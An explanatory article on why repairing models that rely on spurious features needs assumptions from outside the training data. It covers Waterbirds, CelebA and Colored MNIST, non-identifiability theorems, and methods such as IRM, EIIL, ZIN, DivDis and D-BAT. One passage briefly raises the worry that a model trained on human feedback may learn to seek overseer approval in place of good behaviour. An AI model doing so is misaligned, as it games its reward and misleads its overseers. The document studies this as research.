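# What assumptions let spurious-feature repair work without shifted data

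## What it means to repair a model that relies on a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but that the developers do not want the model to use. Models often pick up such features because training favours any pattern that predicts the label. Repairing a model means changing it or its training so that it stops relying on the spurious feature. The usual example is an image classifier that is meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds but relies largely on the background.

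Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the dataset for this case, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and deliberately built in the flaw. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the resulting counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

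The intended feature is the one the developers want the model to base its output on, which here is the bird's appearance. The background is the spurious feature. All examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups, two of which are small.

### How a high average hides a failing group

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training set. It minimises

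(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output on the i-th of n examples, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. Each example carries the same weight, so a group counts in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of the terms in the sum.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this way and measured its accuracy on new pictures from each group.

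| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Weighted by the training shares, the four accuracies average 97.3%, yet the network mislabels more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land. This failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, or min over groups g of P(f(x) = y | g). Here it is 72.6%. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network of the same design and got the same 97.3% average, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, more than twelve points lower.

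On this dataset, a rule that used only the background would get the 4,555 matching pictures right and the other 240 wrong. Its average accuracy would be 95.0%, only 2.3 points below that of a real network, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Published averages also depend on how the researchers weighted the groups. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so Sagawa and colleagues weight their results by each group's share of the training data before averaging. Kumar does not, and reports 85.8% overall for an ordinary ResNet-50. With the training weights, Kumar's group accuracies average about 97.0%, so the low overall figure does not mean the network is much worse.

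Training accuracy doesn't help either. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and failed only on new pictures. Kumar attributes this to networks using one shared rule for the large groups and memorising the exceptions one at a time. If that is right, the network could classify all 56 correctly while learning very little from them about waterbirds.

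The test set revealed the failure because it is shifted data, meaning data in which the spurious feature predicts the label less well than in training, or not at all. In the Waterbirds test set, the background carries no information about the kind of bird. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could arrange this only because they made the pictures themselves. A developer would more typically set aside a random part of the training data, which would have the same skew. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain five or six waterbirds on land, too few to measure the model's accuracy on them with confidence.

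### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Nothing in an image's pixels indicates that a model should not rely on the background. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link is due to chance or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Instead, they found four kinds of complaint about a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it causes social or ethical harm.

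One of their examples fits all four complaints. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. Another of their examples shows why the causal definition is a poor guide to what developers should remove. The moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

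*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, offers another criterion, which is that features are spurious because their link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. This test is reasonable for someone who has data from several settings, but someone who has only the training set cannot apply it and has to rely on what the developers intended. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on finding and editing the internal features of language models, explicitly objects to signals because they are unintended, however well they predict.

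Defining spurious features by intent also works for data other than photographs. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, and the scores can depend on an answer's length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as a spurious feature in the scoring of mathematical reasoning, and reports that standard reward models' scores fluctuate with length and drop markedly for longer answers. Length is easy to measure and often predictive, but it is spurious here because the developers wanted the score to reflect the reasoning.

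### What settles the choice when several rules fit

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify such pictures correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set drawn in the same way cannot show which rule the network learned. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

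That network was fully connected, so every unit in a layer received input from every unit in the previous layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, could not have used the location shortcut, so it would have learned a different rule from the same data. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well, and the architecture is one part of it. An inductive bias can happen to suit the developers' purpose, as the convolutional design does here for location, but it contains no information about that purpose. The convolutional network could presumably still have learned to count white pixels.

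### Partial and complete correlation

A disambiguating example is a correctly labelled example for which the intended and spurious features predict different labels, such as a waterbird on land. The Waterbirds training set contains 240 disambiguating examples, 5% of the total. The correlation is partial if a training set has some disambiguating examples and complete if it has none.

Even a few such examples matter. Under partial correlation, a rule based on the background alone makes mistakes in training (240 of them in Waterbirds), which is weak evidence against the rule. Under complete correlation, it makes no mistakes, so the training data provide no evidence against it. Most published repair methods need partial correlation because they typically find the exceptions, or ask someone to label them, and then give them more weight. *Sparse Feature Circuits* likewise observes that nearly all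 earlier work depends on labelled data in which the unintended signal predicts the label less well than the intended one.

Two other datasets come up almost as often as Waterbirds.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender. Its training set contains 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, according to *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026).

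In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The task is to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. Gender is the spurious feature because pronouns and first names reveal it, and some occupations are mostly male or mostly female.

Both correlations are partial, and the one in CelebA is strong only for men. Gender alone is a bad predictor of hair colour, since a rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would misclassify 73,016 of the 162,770 training faces. But only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can answer "not blond" for any man and seldom be wrong. Ordinary training therefore does worst on blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network reached 94.8% accuracy on CelebA on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

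Researchers who want a spurious feature to correlate perfectly with the label usually have to construct the dataset themselves. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the spurious feature predicts every training label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* restricts Bias in Bios to male professors and female nurses, so that a classifier can score perfectly by detecting either profession or gender. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) starts from restaurant reviews and keeps only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not, which leaves 4,038 training examples.

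The condition can also arise outside the laboratory, when the examples of each class come from different sources. If one hospital supplies the sick patients and another the healthy ones, every trace of the hospital predicts the label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also cites a worry about language models trained on human feedback. If the people giving the feedback cannot reliably judge the harder answers, "the overseer approves of this" and "this is good behaviour" may predict the training reward equally well.

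### What entitles a method to choose

Lee and colleagues describe a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand, where a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both score perfectly. One correctly labelled picture of a cow in the desert can be enough to show which classifier the developers wanted. The problem is harder when no such picture is available, because removing one feature and keeping the other then needs some other justification.

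A repair method has to stop the model from relying on the background while keeping it able to classify birds. A model that answers "landbird" to every picture meets only the first requirement and is useless. The method also cannot determine from the training set alone which feature is spurious, because a developer who wanted to sort landscapes into water and land could start from the same completely correlated pictures with the same two labels. For that developer, the bird would be the spurious feature.

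Repair methods therefore need an assumption from outside the data, and most rely on one of four. Some assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, so its early mistakes point to the examples that break the correlation, as in Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice. Some assume that the intended rule is the simpler one, although Ye and colleagues list neural networks' preference for simple patterns, such as backgrounds, as one cause of the problem. Others assume that developers can obtain a small, separate validation set in which every group is equally large, which is in effect a small amount of shifted data. And some assume that people who inspect a model's internal features can recognise which ones are irrelevant to the task, as in SHIFT, the editing procedure that *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced for cases where the spurious feature and the intended one are completely correlated.

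## Why the training data cannot say which feature is intended

The Waterbirds training set has only 240 disambiguating examples, meaning ones in which the features point to different labels, but adding more would not generally settle which feature the developers intended. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) constructs a dataset that still fits two opposite accounts of which feature is spurious, even though two features point to different labels in almost a third of its examples.

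### One dataset, two histories

Each example has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1. Lin and colleagues later turn this setup into pictures of handwritten digits, where X₁ is the digit's shape and X₂ is its colour, so I use those names here. Half of the examples come from each of two environments, which are batches of data gathered under different conditions.

In the shape history, shape causes the label. A fair coin toss sets the shape, X₁. The label copies X₁ with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the other value. Colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, which averages 0.85. Colour is spurious, and shape is the invariant feature because it directly causes the label and its link to the label is equally strong in both environments.

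In the colour history, the coin flip sets the colour X₂, and the label takes the value of X₂ with probability 0.85. Shape then takes the value of the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2, which averages 0.75. Now colour is invariant and shape is spurious.

The copying errors are independent, so the pooled probabilities are products. In the shape history, both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. Shape alone matches with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, colour alone with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The colour history has the same two averages, 0.75 for shape and 0.85 for colour, so it gives the same four probabilities.

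| Features that match the label | Shape history, env. 1 | Shape history, env. 2 | Colour history, env. 1 | Colour history, env. 2 | Pooled, either history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

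The environments differ, but the averages are exactly equal. In both histories, half of each row also has Y = 0 and half has Y = 1, so the joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y is the same.

A repair method takes a dataset and returns a model. Given the same pooled distribution, that model relies on shape with the same probability p, whichever history is true. The method therefore succeeds with probability p under the shape history and at most 1 − p under the colour history, so under at least one of them its chance of success is no more than one half, however much pooled data it has.

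Shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of the examples. If shape is intended, the 11.25% in which only shape matches the label are the disambiguating examples, and the 21.25% in which only colour matches are labelling errors. If colour is intended, it is the other way round. The label matches colour in 65% of these conflicts, but that only reflects colour being the better predictor in the pooled data, which is true in both histories.

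Researchers often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the labels contain no such errors. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies what it calls one of the most canonical cases, in which the intended features predict every training label and the spurious ones do not. Under that assumption, a single conflict between the features is enough to show which feature is spurious. In Lin and colleagues' example, neither feature predicts every label, so even many conflicts cannot show this.

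### From the example to a theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the result to pooled data in general. Write Xᵥ for the invariant features and Xₛ for the spurious ones. The learner sees the label Y and an input X that combines Xᵥ and Xₛ without losing information. Provided that P(Xₛ, Y) ≠ 0, there are alternative features X′ᵥ and X′ₛ such that

- X′ᵥ ≠ Xᵥ and X′ᵥ ∩ Xₛ ≠ ∅;
- with X′ᵥ as the invariant features, X′ₛ as the spurious ones and some added noise, the resulting distribution is again P(X, Y).

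In words, the same data always have a second possible history, in which something that was spurious is invariant.

The proof swaps the features' roles and rebuilds the label from the spurious one. With one feature of each kind, any joint distribution factorises as

P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y) = P(Xₛ) · P(Y | Xₛ) · P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ).

Read from left to right, the three factors describe how to generate the data. The first step draws Xₛ and renames it X′ᵥ. The second draws a random number η₁ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the label to the smallest y for which P(Y ≤ y | Xₛ) ≥ η₁. In the digit example, when colour is 1, this makes the label 0 if η₁ is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise, so the label still matches the colour 85% of the time. The third step uses a second random number to draw the old invariant feature from P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ) and renames it X′ₛ. The product of the three factors is the original distribution.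 If there are several invariant features, the proof moves only one to the spurious side.

The recipe reproduces the pooled distribution but does not construct environments. Constructing them is easy in the digit example, because any two rates for shape that average 75% will work.

The theorem applies to a learner that has only input–label pairs pooled across environments, with no record of which environment each pair came from. It holds for any dataset size and network design, though a network's inductive bias may still happen to favour the right feature.

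### Intended features and causes

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature. They define invariant features as the direct causes of the label Y, because the probability of Y given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act on Y itself. Applying their theorem to repair requires the further choice of equating "intended" with "direct cause of the label", since which feature is intended depends on what the developers want.

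Developers may want a model to use a feature that doesn't cause the label, or to ignore one that does. Developers of a pneumonia detector want it to use signs of disease in the lung, even though these are effects of pneumonia. If managers took applicants' gender into account when hiring, gender is a direct cause of the label "hired" in the company's records, but developers may well want a model to ignore it.

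The limit is harder to escape without the causal definition. A developer who somehow learned that the shape history was the true one would know which feature is invariant, but might still want a colour detector, like the developer who sorts landscapes.

Definitions based on stability, like the one from Ye and colleagues, also miss some correlations that a developer may not want a model to use. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. But if gender predicted occupation equally well in every country and every year, the correlation would not count as spurious, and a developer who objected to its use would need another reason to remove it.

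### Colored MNIST and its twin

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST, where the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every shape perfectly scores only 75%. They colour each digit red or green so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

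Lin and colleagues built a twin dataset, MCOLOR, which follows the colour history. The two datasets have the same distribution of shape, colour and label in their pooled training data, but in MCOLOR's test set shape matches the label only 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues then ran the same methods on both datasets.

A rule that used only shape would score 75% on the Colored MNIST test set and 10% on the MCOLOR test set, while a rule that used only colour would score 10% and 85%. Most trained models fall in between. If a model follows shape in a fraction q of the cases where shape and colour disagree, and makes no other errors, its expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65q on Colored MNIST and 0.85 − 0.75q on MCOLOR. Solving for q gives a rough measure of how much each model relies on shape.

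| Method | Uses true environments | Accuracy, Colored MNIST | Accuracy, MCOLOR | Implied q, Colored MNIST | Implied q, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% | 7% | 7% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% | 17% | 14% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% | 88% | 90% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 87% | 0% |

Each method that had only the pooled data behaved nearly the same on both datasets, and whether that counted as success depended on the test set. The training accuracies also barely differed. For example, ordinary training reached 86.4% on one dataset and 86.3% on the other.

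Ordinary training relies on colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the pooled data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, calculated this for a two-bit version of Colored MNIST with labels of −1 and +1. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, the prediction that minimises squared error is −0.31, so its sign follows colour. Once the colour correlation reverses, this predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

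Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Here that weight was evidently too small. Shape becomes the better predictor in conflicts only when a colour rule's mistakes count more than about 1.9 times as much as its successes (0.2125 / 0.1125).

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) tries to reconstruct the missing environments. It starts with a reference model, usually an ordinary network, and divides the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. If the reference model relies on colour, the best division puts the examples where colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. EIIL then trains a new model to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in both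 groups.

In the pooled data, shape matches the label in 75% of each group (0.6375 / 0.85 in the first and 0.1125 / 0.15 in the second), so it looks perfectly stable. Colour always matches the label in the first group and never in the second. EIIL therefore keeps shape. This is correct on Colored MNIST, but on MCOLOR the same steps discard the invariant feature, which is colour.

IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, is Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, and it was the only one to learn shape on one dataset and colour on the other. It looks for a representation Φ of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average label given Φ(X) must be the same everywhere:

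E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment 1] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment 2].

On Colored MNIST, shape passes this test because it predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both environments, while colour fails because its accuracy goes from 80% to 90%. On MCOLOR, colour passes with 85% in both environments, and shape fails because it goes from 80% to 70%. Recording which environment each example came from therefore keeps the information that pooling removes. It also provides a little shifted data, since colour on Colored MNIST predicts the label less well in the 80% environment than in the pooled data.

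Developers sometimes discard the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST carefully shuffled the data. When no record of environments exists, Lin and colleagues propose inferring them from side information such as timestamps.

Environment labels are not always enough to identify the invariant features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model in which the spurious features are effects of the label, with a strength that may vary by environment. If the strength is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. The same problem arises when the correlation is complete in every environment, because both features then always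 match the label and pass IRM's test equally well. The condition that the paper proves sufficient, apart from some degenerate cases, requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, although fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

Even when the environments do identify the feature, an algorithm may fail to find it. IRM is hard to compute exactly, so the practical version penalises the model whenever rescaling its output would lower the loss in some environment. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which shape is 90% reliable and colour is 80% or 75% reliable, depending on the environment. When colour's correlation was reversed, the squared-error loss was 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training, and 0.38 for the practical version of IRM.

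### The same limit for graphs

The argument also holds for data other than digits, and when the invariant feature is an effect of the label rather than a cause. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) study networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In their simplest model, the label determines two subgraphs, each with some chance of error, and these are joined to form the input. The invariant subgraph fails to match the label with probability α in every environment, while the spurious one fails to match it with a probability β that varies across environments.

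If α = 0.2 in two environments, and β is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other, each subgraph mismatches the label in 20% of the pooled data, so swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. Chen and colleagues state the general result in their Proposition 3.4, that some pairs of training sets have the same joint distribution of graphs and labels but different invariant subgraphs, and any learning algorithm fails on at least one set in each pair. Setting α to 0.25 and the average β to 0.15 reproduces Lin and colleagues' four probabilities.

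Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an assumption they call variation consistency. Formally, H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y) in every training environment, where C and S are the hidden variables behind the invariant and spurious subgraphs and H measures how uncertain each remains once the label is known. The idea is that the same subgraph should be more strongly related to the label in every environment. This excludes the example with β = 0.1 and 0.3.

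Chen and colleagues write that the assumption also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but as stated it does not. In the shape history, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. In the colour history, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is the stronger predictor in all four environments, so both histories satisfy the assumption and it cannot be used to choose between them.

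GALA, the method Chen and colleagues built on this theory, still does well in their experiments. On a graph version of Colored MNIST, it scored 68.9%, against 21.6% for ordinary training. But they chose each method's final model and settings by accuracy on a validation set in which the colour correlation was reversed, as in the test set. For the artificial two-subgraph data, they also used validation sets with a weaker spurious correlation than the training sets. These validation sets are shifted data, so the results do not show that the training set and the consistency assumption are enough by themselves.

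### Why the methods still work on benchmarks

Repair methods that use no environment labels often succeed on standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used EIIL to raise worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while a method that had the true group labels reached 84.6%. These results don't contradict the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every process that could have produced the data. A benchmark's data came from only one such process, and its designers decided in advance which feature would count as spurious, so a method succeeds if its assumption happens to match their choice.

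Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour was the better predictor, ordinary training learned it, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor, ordinary training learned shape, and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier. However, writing that classifier requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

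A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows the same pattern. They compared EIIL with ordinary training in six settings and recorded the worst accuracy across four test environments. In one setting, the invariant feature matched the label 80% of the time and the spurious feature about 95%. EIIL scored 59.4% there, and ordinary training scored 7.6%. In another, the invariant feature was the stronger predictor, matching the label 90% of the time compared with about 85% for the spurious feature. EIIL scored 16.8% in that setting, and ordinary training scored 57.3%. A developer with only the pooled data would not know which case applied.

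Waterbirds suits methods that rely on a network learning the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network's outputs for landbirds on land during training and found that the part due to the background settled much faster than the part due to the bird. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better on Waterbirds when they stopped training the reference model early, and they suspect this is because networks pick up background colour first.

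For methods that do have environments or groups to compare, Zhou and colleagues similarly write that comparing correlations across environments is roughly enough to find the spurious signal in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, because that signal is simple and shifts strongly. They expect such methods to work less well when the shifts are subtle and involve many dimensions.

A general statistical signature of spurious features could identify them from the training data, but the obvious candidate, how well a feature separates the labels, is unreliable. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared intended and spurious features on this measure across several datasets and found only marginal differences. In some cases, including a set of films and a set of emotional speech recordings, the spurious features separated the labels as well as the intended ones or better.

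Other methods use information from outside the training set and state their assumptions explicitly. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers language models fine-tuned on a narrow task. Its method needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it assumes that the feature and the task were independent in the broad pretraining data, so the pretrained model would not predict their correlation. The method looks for the feature in the dominant direction of change in the model's weights during fine-tuning. The theorem does not rule this out, because the extra information comes from pretraining. If the feature and the task were already correlated in the pretraining data, the assumption would fail and the method might not find the feature.

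## Taking stock of what the data contain

The first step in any repair is to list all the available information that could reveal cases where the spurious feature does not predict the label, including sources that are easy to overlook, such as pretraining data, dates, locations and unlabelled files. The table ranks what a developer may find, starting with the information that requires the fewest assumptions.

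| Information at hand | Example | What the developer must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled disambiguating examples | The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds | Confidence that their labels are right |
| Known environments | The hospital each scan came from | A reason to think the intended feature predicts the label equally well in all of them |
| Side variables | The date or place of each photograph | The same, and a reason to think the variable has no link of its own to the label |
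| Unlabelled inputs on which the features disagree | Unlabelled scans from a new hospital | A choice between the rules that fit the training labels |
| None of these | Only pictures in which bird and background match | An assumption about how networks learn, which rules are likely or what people can recognise |

The order is only a rule of thumb. If the correlation is complete in every environment, a record of the environments is less useful than a set of unlabelled exceptions, because someone can label a few of the exceptions.

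### Why reweighting needs exceptions

Developers who have labelled exceptions usually give them more weight. Suppose there are G groups and group g makes up a share p_g of the training set. Ordinary training minimises Σ p_g L_g, where L_g is the average loss in group g. A developer who wants every group to count equally should minimise (1/G) Σ L_g instead, and multiplying the loss of each example in group g by

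w_g = 1 / (G · p_g)

turns the first sum into the second.

In Waterbirds this gives each landbird on land a weight of 0.34 and each waterbird on land 21.4. If only one waterbird on land were left, its weight would be about 1,185, and a quarter of the total weight would depend on a single picture. If none were left, p_g would be zero and the weight would be undefined. Substituting a large number would not help, because there would be no loss to multiply. Reweighting therefore has a coverage condition: every group the developer cares about must appear in the training data.

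Methods that set the weights in other ways also need examples that break the correlation. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, but a group with no examples has no loss to measure. Just Train Twice upweights the training examples that a first network misclassifies, but if the background is perfectly correlated with the label, a network that relies on the background misclassifies none of them.

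Lee and colleagues ran both methods on Waterbirds after removing all 240 exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for ordinary training, 26.5% for Just Train Twice and 47.1% for Group DRO, all worse than guessing. On a set of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" revealed the label, the two reweighting methods reached about 40%, compared with 22.8% for ordinary training and 33.3% for guessing. Because there were no exceptions to upweight, those gains presumably came from other differences in training.

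### Environments and side variables

IRM requires a label showing which environment each example came from. Often the data contain only indirect evidence of this, such as a timestamp or a pair of coordinates. Lin and colleagues designed ZIN for this case. It uses a side variable Z to divide the data into environments, and learns the division and the model together.

The model has two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier ω that predicts the label from them. A function ρ looks only at Z and assigns each example to one of K environments, or partly to several. For each environment k there is also a specialist classifier ωₖ, which uses the same features but only has to do well there. The objective is

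min over Φ, ω; max over ρ, ω₁, …, ω_K: R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)],

where R is the average loss over all the data, Rₖ is the part of it from environment k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much a specialist improves on the shared classifier. If the features predict the label in the same way everywhere, specialists gain nothing and the penalty is zero. The maximisation looks for the division that makes the current features look least stable, and the minimisation looks for features that stay stable under any such division.

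In the digit example from Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, suppose shape is the invariant feature and a timestamp separates the two environments perfectly. A model that uses only shape has a log loss of 0.811 bits and no penalty. A model that uses both shape and colour has a loss of 0.511, but classifiers specialised to each environment can lower this to 0.499 because colour is more reliable in one environment than in the other. The penalty is this difference of 0.012 multiplied by λ, so λ has to exceed about 24 for the shape-only model to have the lower total objective.

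Two conditions determine whether the method finds the invariant features Xᵥ. H again measures remaining uncertainty, here about the label Y.

- H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every ρ. Once the invariant features are known, the side variable adds nothing about the label.
- For every spurious feature Xₛ there is some ρ for which H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) is at least some positive constant. The side variable can reveal that the feature's link to the label changes.

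Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient, given some technical assumptions, and that both are necessary. The method drops an invariant feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The main proof covers a model that picks from a list of separate features, and an extension covers linear combinations. Neither covers a deep network that extracts its features from pixels.

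The first condition also rules out making the side variable Z from the labels. If Z reveals the label, ρ can put all the examples with Y = 1 in one environment, and then even the invariant feature looks unstable. Lin and colleagues show that the same happens when a method can freely assign each training example to an environment, as EIIL does.

A user can check the second condition only for spurious features that someone has already named and measured. The first condition is harder to check because it involves the invariant features, which the user is still trying to find. Testing whether Z improves a model that already uses the whole input is not a good substitute, because the test can reject a good side variable. In the digit example, the timestamp improves such a model from 0.511 to 0.499 bits, even though it satisfies both conditions.

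Lin and colleagues therefore fall back on causal knowledge. Z must be neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label, and the invariant features must account for any remaining association between Z and the label. In their experiment on classifying land cover from satellite data, they trained on other continents and tested on Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% when Z was latitude and longitude and 62.5% when Z was climate, which breaks this rule. They attribute the lower ZIN score to climate carrying information of its own about land cover.

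More side variables can help. Another test used CelebA to detect smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. Ordinary training had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN matched this with one side variable and reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels themselves. But one of the seven variables was "high cheekbones", and since smiling lifts the cheeks, annotators may have marked it partly because the person was smiling. The variable would then be partly an effect of the label, a violation that can't be detected from the benchmark score alone.

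### Unlabelled inputs on which the features disagree

A developer may have no record of environments but plenty of new, unlabelled inputs. If some show waterbirds on land, a bird classifier and a background classifier will disagree on those images. Two methods from 2022 use such inputs to find several rules that fit the labelled data, and leave the choice between them for later.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels. On the unlabelled inputs, the method minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues argue against simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the first would disagree completely while using the same feature.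 A further term keeps each head from giving every input the same label.

Someone must then pick a head. DivDis finds the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments. A person can also choose by looking at a map of the image regions each head relies on, but has to know which region matters. On Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. With four labels, it did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. However, its unlabelled inputs came from the benchmark's original validation set, where the correlation does not hold.

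Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained separate models one after the other. In their method, D-BAT, the first model learns in the ordinary way. The second fits the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input:

−log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give different labels if each draws its answer independently.

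One test by Pagliardini and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, while in the test set only the vehicle determined the label. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance, and the better of the two D-BAT models scored 73.3%. When the unlabelled photographs used by D-BAT showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats, the score fell to 58.0%. The team chose the better model by validation accuracy. A validation set with the same complete correlation could not have distinguished the two models, so choosing between them also needs labelled shifted data.

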